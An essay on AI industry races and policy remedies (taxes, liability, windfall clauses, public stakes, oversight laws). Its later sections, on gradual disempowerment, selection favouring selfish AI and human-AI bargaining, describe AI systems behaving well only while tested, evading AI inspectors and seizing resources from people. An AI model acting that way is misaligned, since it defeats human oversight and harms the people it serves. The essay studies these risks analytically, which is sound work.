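Many critics suspect that AI companies want rules for their own benefit. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want to slow down because they are spending so much money. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports a fear that the safety campaign will push aside American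 companies that favour open models. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's latest proposals.

The companies would probably benefit from a cap on what each can give up to compete, because it would raise both companies' expected gains, as in the two-company contest described earlier. Even companies that cared nothing about safety would therefore welcome it. But they would gain because the cap relieves the pressure on both of them to make sacrifices, and this also helps everyone else if those sacrifices were endangering the public. The fact that companies would profit from a rule is therefore poor evidence about whether the rule is good.

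A rule's likely effect on competitors is more informative. An evaluation team that costs $20 million a year is a trivial expense for a company that spends $10 billion, but a fifth of the budget of one that spends $100 million. Exempting small developers mostly solves this problem, and the FRONTIER Act uses spending thresholds to exempt them from its costlier duties.

Open models are a harder case. A developer that has published a model can't withdraw it, so requiring developers to be able to withdraw dangerous models would in effect ban publishing them. Such a ban might be justified for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would also remove a source of cheap competition.

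Amodei's waiting period is a poor way to protect the leading company. If it applied only to models much stronger than existing ones, the leader would often have to wait first, while its rivals caught up. A freeze that kept every company at its current level would protect the leader much better.

The threat of capture is a good reason to stop companies from writing the details of their own rules, but not to leave them without common rules. Some of the critics agree. Karpf accepts Amodei's claim that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks regulation is necessary but Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. Legislators can also ask AI companies to publish any safety methods that a new law would force their rivals to use. The Diamond Match Company made a similar concession when it surrendered its patent on the safer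 ingredient before Congress taxed white phosphorus matches.

### Values that companies have little reason to protect together

Nearly all of these agreements concern safety. The employees' letter, the accord and Amodei's plan deal mainly with dangerous abilities, loss of control and the speed of development. They wouldn't make a lender keep its reviewers, and they do little about privacy or working hours. Slower development could help indirectly by giving legislatures more time, and Amodei mentions public deliberation as one reason for slowing down.

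AI companies have a special reason to cooperate on safety. If one of them caused a disaster, frightened customers and angry legislators might punish the whole industry, much as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear operator, so each company gains when its rivals are careful. That reason doesn't extend to privacy. If customers catch a company spying on them, they may switch to its rivals, and if they don't notice, the rivals can do the same. Either way, the rivals have little reason to pay for inspectors.

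Competition law makes some other values even harder to protect in this way. Employers who agreed among themselves to limit working hours could break antitrust law, although they can usually negotiate such limits with a union. The lenders' agreement would also be open to legal challenge, because applicants would wait longer and pay more for their loans. The lenders would have to persuade a court that the chance to argue with a human being was worth the delay and expense.

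## Taxes, liability and shared gains

The lenders would need neither an agreement nor a court's approval if they gained nothing by dropping their reviewers. In their payoff table, a charge of 1.5 points on any lender without reviewers was enough to remove that gain. Taxes, liability and promises to share the winnings all leave each competitor free to choose but reduce what it gains by giving up a value.

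### How much a tax or a promise achieves

In Tullock's contest, two companies competing for a prize of 100 each give up 25. If a government taxes what they give up at 100%, each unit costs them twice as much, so each company gives up only 12.5.

A promise to share can have the same effect. If the loser is guaranteed a quarter of the prize, the winner keeps 75 and the loser gets 25. Winning is then worth only 50 more than losing, so the companies compete as they would for a prize of 50, and each again gives up 12.5.

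With a prize V, a tax rate t and a loser's share s, each company gives up

x = V(1 − 2s) / (4(1 + t)).

An equal split (s = ½) removes the contest. The table adds a third measure, in which the winner donates half the prize to the public.

| Measure | Each company gives up | Each company's expected gain | Public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100% tax on what they give up | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
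| Loser gets a quarter of the prize | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Winner donates half the prize | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50 |

The tax costs the companies nothing overall, because each pays 12.5 in tax but gives up 12.5 less. Sharing with each other makes them better off, so they might agree to it without pressure. Donating half the prize halves their expected gain, so they would need some other reason to do it.

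A promise to share works only if the companies believe it. If each thinks there is an even chance that the winner will refuse to pay, the expected gap between winning and losing is 75, and each gives up 18.75. Too much sharing can also do harm, because companies compete partly by making better products, and a company certain of half the prize would have little reason to improve its own. The formula leaves this out because it treats all effort as waste.

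### What a tax has to measure

A tax has to be based on something officials can measure. They could charge the lenders for every refusal that no person had reviewed, but the lenders could avoid the tax as easily as they could evade a minimum standard, by having staff approve refusals without examining them. Taxing lost privacy would be harder still, because officials would have to find each intrusion and put a price on it.

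Electricity is much easier to measure. In *The Intelligence Dividend*, Valenti proposes a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on large AI data centres, or about half a cent for each hour a chip runs. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, this adds 0.25% to the cost. Valenti wants the fee too small for any business to notice, so it would raise money without slowing anyone down. A much higher fee would slow AI development, but it would also fall on safety research, which uses the same chips.

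Economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax, which taxes an activity by the harm it is expected to do to others. For AI, setting the tax requires estimating how likely a disaster is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that such a tax falls short of the best outcome because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the risk. They instead propose regulating experiments and public release in separate stages.

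### Liability and insurance

With liability, no one has to set a price in advance, because a company pays only if it causes harm. Suppose a company can release a model now or test it for three more months. Releasing it now would earn an extra $20 million but add a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $5 billion. The expected harm is $50 million, so a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would wait.

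But if the company has only $500 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million and it releases the model.

Compulsory insurance could solve this problem. An insurer that covered the full $5 billion would charge at least $50 million more for the untested model, so the company would wait after all. But the insurer would have to estimate each model's risk, and there have been no AI catastrophes to base an estimate on. If it charged every developer the same premium, the careless ones would have no reason to improve.

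American nuclear operators have a partial solution. Each must buy $500 million of private insurance per site, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives every operator a financial interest in the others' safety. But the limit may be far too low for the worst accidents. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost several times as much, and the Japanese government had to take control of the plant's owner to keep it from collapsing.

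Making companies pay for all the harm they cause can also be too much, because they don't receive all the benefit they create. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's working paper *AI Safety and Competition* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) calculates that a company's liability should be D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm from an unsafe system and C is what consumers gain from a safe one for every dollar the company earns.

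Suppose a company has developed a system that has a 5% chance of being unsafe. If the system is safe, releasing it would earn the company 1 and give consumers 3. If it is unsafe, releasing it would cause harm of 40. On average, society would gain 3.8 and lose 2, so release is worthwhile. A company liable for all 40 would expect to earn 0.95 and pay 2, so it would keep the system off the market. If it were liable for only 10, it would expect to pay 0.5 and would release the system.

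### A disaster that happens whoever goes first

A company has a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin it along with everyone else. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this reason can disappear in a race. Suppose two rivals can each build an AI that costs 10 and is worth 100 to the winner, but has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs each rival 2,000. A rival that goes first expects (0.9 × 100) − 10 − (0.1 × 2,000) = −120. If it lets the other go first, it expects −200. Going first is better by 80, and the difference would still be 80 if the disaster were ten times as large.

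This holds only if the other side will go ahead regardless. If each side expects the other to wait, neither loses anything by waiting, and a larger potential disaster gives both more reason to wait. Tan mentions a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that the danger can make cooperation stable if the rivals choose before the race begins.

Tan proposes a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys the AI. A developer would deposit money before deployment and lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice the harm to each rival, or 4,000 in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could post enough to cover a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless deployments.

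The necessary deposit may be smaller than Tan suggests. Tan wants an uncertified developer to lose the deposit even if nothing goes wrong, but the formula counts that loss only in the 10% of cases where the AI fails. If the loss were certain, a deposit of 400 would have the same effect. The certifier would still need a reliable way to tell safe systems from dangerous ones.

### Losses that nobody can claim for

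Competition can erode many human values without giving anyone a strong legal case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A loan applicant rejected by an AI system might have persuaded a human reviewer to approve the loan, but can't prove it, and the loan may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

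Even a clear mistake may not be enough to win damages. The credit agency TransUnion wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers, and 8,185 of them sued as a group. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages for the error. It held that the others had suffered no concrete harm from having misleading files.

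Legislators can set fixed damages so that victims don't have to prove what they lost. An Illinois law lets people claim $1,000 or $5,000 for each violation if a company collects their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under this law, and later shut down the face recognition system on its social network.

Fixed payments are less useful when humans lose influence. Liability can't protect a value that nobody has a legal right to. If a government listened less to voters because it no longer needed them, no voter could show which decision would have gone differently, and no company would have broken a promise to anyone.

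### Why a winner would share

Sharing the prize reduces the advantage of going first, so it can work even if nobody can calculate the damage. But the loser's share might have to be large. In Tan's example, the loser would need about 49% of the prize for each rival to wait as long as would be best for both. If the disaster's damage to each rival were only 20, the loser would need about 14%.

The best-known proposal is *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. AI companies would promise to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. They would have to promise this before any company had a serious prospect of earning them. A company that never expects to earn such a windfall gives up little by promising to donate part of it, and may gain goodwill from the public and its employees.

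Promises to donate windfall profits are becoming more expensive as companies come to see a windfall as more likely. If a company sees a one in a thousand chance of a windfall from which it would donate $500 billion, the promise has an expected cost of $500 million. At one in ten, the expected cost is $50 billion. Investors may also prefer a rival that has made no such promise.

A company might still sign if a less intense race made it safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled this choice in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They found that companies benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. This fits the contest, where donating half the prize lowers each company's expected gains by 12.5, so signing makes sense if the company values the reduced danger more than that. But Bova and colleagues stress that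 companies must believe each other's commitments.

OpenAI's experience suggests that competition can help undo a company's promise to share its gains if it wins. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything more going to the non-profit that controlled it. It removed the cap in 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26% instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had explained that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many strong competitors.

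### Public stakes in AI companies

Newer schemes would give the public a share without waiting for a windfall. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital gains and lower taxes on wages. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presented these as early ideas, and in August the company announced grants for 14 independent projects to test and challenge them (OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026)).

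Giving the public a stake in AI companies has support from both the left and the right. President Trump said that making Americans partners in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half, but there was no legal mechanism for either plan (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). OpenAI then discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American.

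RadicalxChange's *Two radical ways to share AI ownership* argues that an ownership stake is harder to take away than a benefit payment, which lasts only as long as it is politically convenient. Companies might offer such stakes voluntarily to avoid harsher measures later.

A public stake in the companies would give the public a share of the gains, but it probably wouldn't slow the race. If the public owns 5% of both companies in the contest, it receives 5% of the winnings and bears 5% of the costs, so the other owners' best choice is still to give up 25. The companies would have more reason to hold back if they owned shares in each other. If each owned a quarter of its rival, each would give up about 16.7. Something like this already exists, since Google develops its own AI and held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, but competition authorities tend to distrust rivals that own shares in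 each other.

A public stake could even weaken regulation. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that a stake would encourage the government to stop AI companies from losing value. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's valuation by a tenth would cost the public fund $4.25 billion, so officials might hesitate to impose it.

Money is also poor compensation for a country that fears attack. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* therefore combines shared income with access to technology and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons similarly promised help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Most countries accepted, but the states that already had nuclear weapons kept them.

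### Liability and sharing compared

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons why AI companies race. They want the prize for being early, and they ignore most of the danger that their speed creates for the others. Sharing the prize addresses the first reason and liability addresses the second, so the paper's model gives a rough comparison of the two tools.

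Gan models three companies that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy what all three stand to gain. Gan takes the starting figures from a published scenario in which racing companies have a 75% risk of catastrophe, then repeats the exercise with a 25% risk.

| What changes | Risk, starting from 75% | Risk, starting from 25% |
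|---|---|---|
| Being early no longer helps a company win the prize | 12% | about 10% |
| Each company counts all the danger its own research creates, instead of a third | 33% | about 8% |
| Both | 6% | 4% |

Removing the advantage of speed helps much more than counting the danger when the risk is high, and slightly less when the risk is low. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and the model includes only harm to the companies themselves. Neither tool works perfectly, but the figures suggest that either could achieve a lot if it did.

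Paying for safety achieves less in the same model. If every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. The companies would respond to the lower risk by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing, leaving less for their customers.

Companies could also share their discoveries. Gan finds that if all of them published their findings immediately, they would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together, because none could get ahead. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it would help foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse the technology.

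### Why more companies can mean more risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how the number of companies affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, while safety makes a disaster less likely but slows the company's progress towards AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause a disaster.

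A much simpler example behaves similarly. Suppose every company has the same budget, and its chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. If the winner spent 25% of its budget on speed, its AI has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. The winner gets 100 if its AI is safe, and every company loses 100 if there is a disaster.

| Companies | Share of budget spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Each company's expected result |
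|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 |

A company with more competitors has less to lose from being reckless, because it probably wouldn't win the prize anyway and most of the danger comes from the others. With more than three companies, all of them would be better off if nobody built the AI, but they still race. With five, a company that dropped out would expect to lose 29 instead of 14, because the other four would carry on without it.

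Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of companies above which they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", since a catastrophe would affect them either way. This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on development, but so could self-interest or inconsistency. Their behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the industry has passed the critical number.

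### When one company's restraint spreads

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals then slow down too. In the example with three companies, if one commits to spending 20% of its budget on speed instead of 25%, the other two do best by cutting theirs to 24%. The risk of disaster falls from 25% to about 23%. The careful company's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.7, and the others' rises to 4.

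Going further is less attractive. If the careful company cuts its spending on speed to 10%, the others cut theirs to 22% and the risk falls to about 20%. The others then expect to gain 12, but the careful company expects to lose 3. A company that cares only about its own results will therefore show some restraint, but not as much as its rivals would like.

Gan is more pessimistic. When one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Small acts of restraint can even make rivals speed up if the prize is too small relative to the rest of a company's value. The prize has to be larger when there are more companies, so restraint spreads most easily when there are only a few.

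Firms might be able to agree to slow down early on but not a year later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose AI becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of safety research. If the firms are equally advanced, they can both pause while their AI is only slightly too far ahead of that research, but beyond a certain point they race.

### Limits on resources and a public project

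Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limiting computing power always delays AGI but can make it more dangerous when it arrives. When few companies are competing, extra resources reduce the risk of disaster because companies spend some of them on safety. For example, a company whose budget fell from 100 to 70 might cut spending on speed from 60 to 50 and on safety from 40 to 20. Above a critical number of companies, extra resources increase the risk, so limiting them helps.

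This complicates the case for capping chips. If the industry has only a few leading developers, a cap may need to come with a rule that protects spending on safety. The delay could still be worthwhile if governments or outside researchers used the time to prepare.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a case for a public AI project that puts safety first. It might reach AGI more safely than a company would, and private companies might become more careful in response. In the example, the risk falls from 25% to just under 24% when a public project that spends 10% of its budget on speed joins the three companies. It falls because the project sometimes wins, even though the companies become very slightly less careful. Replacing one of the companies with the project lowers the risk to about 20%, because it also removes a reckless competitor.

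The project has to stay cautious, because adding it would not reduce the risk at all if it spent 20% on speed. A government that saw AGI as the key to defeating a rival country would be tempted to spend much more than that. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as a country pursuing public AI, but the model that Swiss universities released in 2025 was well behind the leading ones, so it put little pressure on anyone.

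### When companies release too early, or too late

Choi and colleagues study when two companies release their AI, rather than how much they spend on safety. Each can release now or test first. An unsafe system does harm, but the company can then withdraw it. That assumption fits lending software better than it fits an irreversible catastrophe.

Suppose two companies have the same technology, which has a 55% chance of being unsafe. Testing would show for certain whether it is. A safe system earns $100 million in each of two periods for a company with the whole market, and an unsafe one costs it $100 million in liability. A company that releases first keeps 80% of the market. The table shows one company's expected profit in millions of dollars.

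| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests first** | 22.5 | 9 |
| **Company releases now** | 26 | 17.5 |

Each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both skip the tests and earn 17.5 instead of 22.5. Raising the liability to $135 million would make testing the better choice in every case. Reducing the first company's later market share from 80% to 60%, for example by making it easier for customers to switch, would have the same effect.

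Unlike Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Choi and colleagues find that competition can also make companies too slow. If their systems are alike, each company can learn from the other's mistakes and would rather let its rival go first. If the first company gets an 80% share and liability equals one period's profit, a race to the bottom is possible when the chance of an unsafe system is between 50% and about 62%. Between 62% and 73%, the companies may hold back more than is good for their joint profits. Regulators who assumed that competition always causes haste could delay a useful product that companies were already too reluctant to try.

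### Fewer companies, and the power they would hold

These models give governments a reason to allow mergers or limit the number of companies that may build the most capable AI. In the example, going from five companies to two cuts the risk of disaster from 29% to 20%. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities.

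The example keeps the prize at 100, but having fewer companies could make the prize larger, because customers would have less choice and prices might rise. In Tullock's contest, going from ten companies to two cuts their total sacrifice from 90 to 50. If having only two suppliers raised the prize to 180, the total would be 90 again.

Concentration also endangers some values governments might hope to protect. If two companies ran most of the economy's AI, they could keep much of the income that now goes to workers. A government that relied on them for its army and tax revenue would also find it hard to punish either. A fault in one system could disrupt banks and hospitals at the same time. With fewer independent developers, fewer people could show that a company's safety claims were false.

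The risk of catastrophe justifies limits on entry only where another competitor would add to that risk. Governments could license the few developers whose models might cause a catastrophe and leave everyone else free to build products on those models. They could also make the licences temporary, tax the extra profits and require the holders to sell access to rivals on fair terms. Each condition needs a regulator strong enough to impose it on some of the world's richest companies.

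The case for fewer competitors is much weaker in lending. A single lender could keep its reviewers without losing customers to a cheaper rival, but it could also dismiss them to save money, and rejected applicants would have nowhere else to go.

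## Limits on what may be handed over to AI systems

A law could allow only a person to refuse a loan. It would bind a monopoly lender as well as one with many rivals. It is a kind of minimum standard, but it protects human participation itself, so there can be a case for it even where AI makes fewer mistakes than people. The case rests on the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need human participation.

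### Why being needed protects people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence economies, governments and cultures both by steering them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and by supplying the work and thought these systems depend on. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

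In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did the work, that money would by default no longer go to workers.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days. An automated army might not refuse such an order. Countries that live off oil give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and have less reason to listen to everyone else.

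Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems wrote, shared and selected most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed the people who believed it.

Each handover to AI may be sensible. A ministry might let AI draft its regulations because the drafts are better and arrive sooner. The minister still signs the regulations, but can no longer follow the reasoning behind them and relies on a second AI to check it. Voters can still replace the minister, but doing so changes less than it used to.

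Fixing one system can also weaken another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem first, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could then require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI may own, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They could also strengthen people's influence through faster democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests. But Kulveit and colleagues regard these limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more burdensome a limit is, the more people gain by getting around it. They write that "no one has a concrete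 plausible plan" for stopping the process.

### Who would lose influence

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own companies, land and shares after wages disappeared, and AI could invest on their behalf. Income would then go to whoever owned the most, so a few people would more likely end up with most of the power. It is also hard to see how the leaders of a few states and companies would lose control of well-aligned AI, meaning AI that pursued their goals and told them the truth, since there would be few enough of them to coordinate. The essay's guess is that a world in which everyone loses influence despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

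One reply is that wealth doesn't reliably protect its owners through rapid change. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, but lost power to entrepreneurs. Formal authority can also remain after real power is gone. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. That example also partly supports the other side, however, because kings lost much of their power in civil war and revolution, which people could hardly fail to notice.

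Competition could also pressure leaders to give up their own control to AI systems. Suppose one company tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible, and a rival gives the same instruction but adds that its managers must stay in charge. If the extra condition makes the rival's AI any less effective, the first company has an advantage. Nobody knows whether this pressure would be strong enough to overcome the resistance of a small group of people who have strong reasons to keep control.

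When nobody needs people's work, taxes or military service, they lose the same leverage whether power ends up with AI systems or with a few hundred owners. The objection therefore leaves most of the case for protecting human participation intact.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in accounts of gradual disempowerment, feedback between institutions always makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People organise, strike and vote, and may do so long before the technology arrives because they expect it. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth. But strikes work best while employers still need the strikers, which is a reason to act early. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that a slow process leaves time to respond later, with better knowledge and help from AI. That is true only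 if people still have enough influence by then to impose a response.

### Whether selection favours selfish AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will shape AI systems themselves. Natural selection needs variation, copying, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI has all three, since companies use many different systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will tend to copy it.

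Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it expands its own influence at people's expense, whether or not it means any harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word even to an AI that automates a task and leaves many people without jobs. This definition is so broad that it nearly covers a tractor. That makes it easier to show that an AI is selfish, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming than it sounds.

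Developers could train AI to weigh several moral theories, using a simulated parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain and vote. They could also add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and inspect a system's inner workings for signs of deception. Cooperative AIs could band together against exploitative ones, and governments could regulate AI. Hendrycks expects each of these measures to fail sometimes. For example, an AI might behave well only while being tested, just as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. Combining the measures helps because one may stop a system that another misses.

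Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development looks more like the breeding of dogs than like evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and often choose docile ones. AI developers have even more control, because they can redesign a whole system at once and borrow ideas from rivals. Fierce competition between companies could therefore produce obedient AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts that users in an open market will prefer honest and reliable models.

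Domestication mainly serves the breeder, though. A fighting dog obeys its owner, and an AI that perfectly obeys a lender may do nothing for loan applicants. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. So the two sides mostly disagree about how long people will keep deciding which systems get copied. If that decision matters so much, governments should make it one of the first they reserve for people.

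### What people could still bargain with

Some economists and executives hope that people and AI will keep needing each other, so that trade keeps the relationship good for both. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests this hope with a bargaining model in which people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources.

An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to get their cooperation. If that cooperation accounts for 30% of what the AI produces, it will give up at most 30% of the resources. Suppose AI makes the resources people use ten times as productive, so that they need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. People can then be better off than before AI if their cooperation accounts for 30% of output, but not if it accounts for 5%.

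Call the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without people θ, and the share people need to be as well off as before x. Trade alone can keep them that well off only if

x < 1 − θ.

People can also gain leverage by threatening damage, such as cutting off electricity. If the damage would reduce the AI's potential output by a fraction γ, the condition becomes x < 1 − θ + γ. But the same damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output, so this leverage shrinks as AI improves unless people's power to do harm grows as quickly as the AI's output.

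Even while people are needed, they may get less than these limits allow. An AI with a very strong bargaining position would offer people only enough to keep them working, or to match what they would have if talks failed. Either could be less than they had before AI. Once people have no leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. An AI's goals are insatiable if extra resources keep becoming more valuable to it relative to their value to people. With such goals, the care required approaches perfect alignment as the AI becomes more capable.

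Competition among AIs doesn't protect people in this model. Several AIs that wanted human partners would bid up people's share, but never above what human cooperation was worth to them, which falls to nothing as AI becomes independent. Competition among people lowers their share, because groups that can sell an AI the same labour or equipment undercut each other until none gains from the deal. A group that controlled all the chips would have real bargaining power, but everyone else would depend on its goodwill.

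Competition also affects which AIs survive. Suppose caring AIs leave people 10% of their resources, uncaring ones keep everything, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. If inspectors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, the expected loss is 15%, and uncaring AIs die out. If inspectors catch only 30% of them, the expected loss is 9%, and uncaring AIs spread. The danger is greater when the inspectors are themselves AIs from the same population. Even if they catch half at first, uncaring AIs take over once they make up more than a third of the population, because too few honest inspectors are left.

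Mohseni assumes, but does not show, that AI will become more independent, harder to hurt and stronger in bargaining. The survival result also assumes that AIs that keep more resources spread faster, which Boudry and Friederich dispute. An AI with modest goals, or one that could get what it wanted without taking anything from people, might leave them alone. If AI remains a tool, people would be bargaining with whoever controls it, and the model would then describe how much a few powerful people care about the rest.

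A law that requires a human signature makes AI systems and their owners need people again. But somebody has to enforce that law, and Mohseni points out that people would then depend on the enforcer's goodwill. Reserving lending decisions for people would achieve little if people had already handed the courts and the police over to AI systems.

### Functions that the law reserves for people

Sunday closing laws are a precedent for taking something out of competition. A shopkeeper who wants a day off loses customers by closing alone, but if every shop closes, most customers buy on another day. In 1961 the US Supreme Court upheld such laws as a way to provide a common day of rest. However, Jewish shopkeepers who also closed on Saturdays lost a second day's trade.

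Automation has already tested these laws. Most German shops must close on Sundays, and in 2023 a court in the state of Hesse ruled that this included small automated shops with no sales staff. Hesse changed its law the next year to let them open. The change was convenient for shoppers and didn't require anyone to work at a till, but it gave automated shops a day of business that most staffed shops can't have, so a rule that protects only workers can reward businesses that employ none.

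Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include contracts and explicit consent, but in both cases people can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so a lender can't escape the rule by having an employee pass the score along. Britain kept the rule when it left the EU but loosened it in 2025, so companies there may now automate most such decisions if they offer human intervention on request.

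The EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems also require human oversight. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must appoint overseers with the training and authority to do this. When a system identifies someone by their face, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

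The Act also bans some uses. Since February 2025, employers and schools in the EU have generally not been allowed to use AI to infer people's emotions, and police may not use it to predict from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. A ban is easier to check than a duty of oversight, because an inspector only has to find the system.

Unions have won similar limits by contract. The agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike let studios use AI, but they couldn't make writers use it or count its output as a writer's work. A studio therefore couldn't generate a script and pay a writer a lower fee to adapt it. American dockworkers' contract bans fully automated equipment at Atlantic and Gulf coast ports until 2030. Because it covers so many ports, none can undercut the others by installing such equipment. But unions protect their members, who may gain at customers'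 expense, and nobody in these negotiations represents people like the lenders' applicants.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check that the other complies. The pledge may last anyway, because a country that could still retaliate after an attack gains little by letting AI launch its missiles a few minutes sooner, and launching on a false alarm could lead to its own destruction. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

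### Whether human overseers catch errors

Most of these rules assume that a person who checks an AI's work will notice its mistakes. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

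People sometimes resist bad advice. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones. They had other information about each family and the authority to disagree. The radiologists could also disagree, but an image gave them less independent evidence to weigh against the suggestion.

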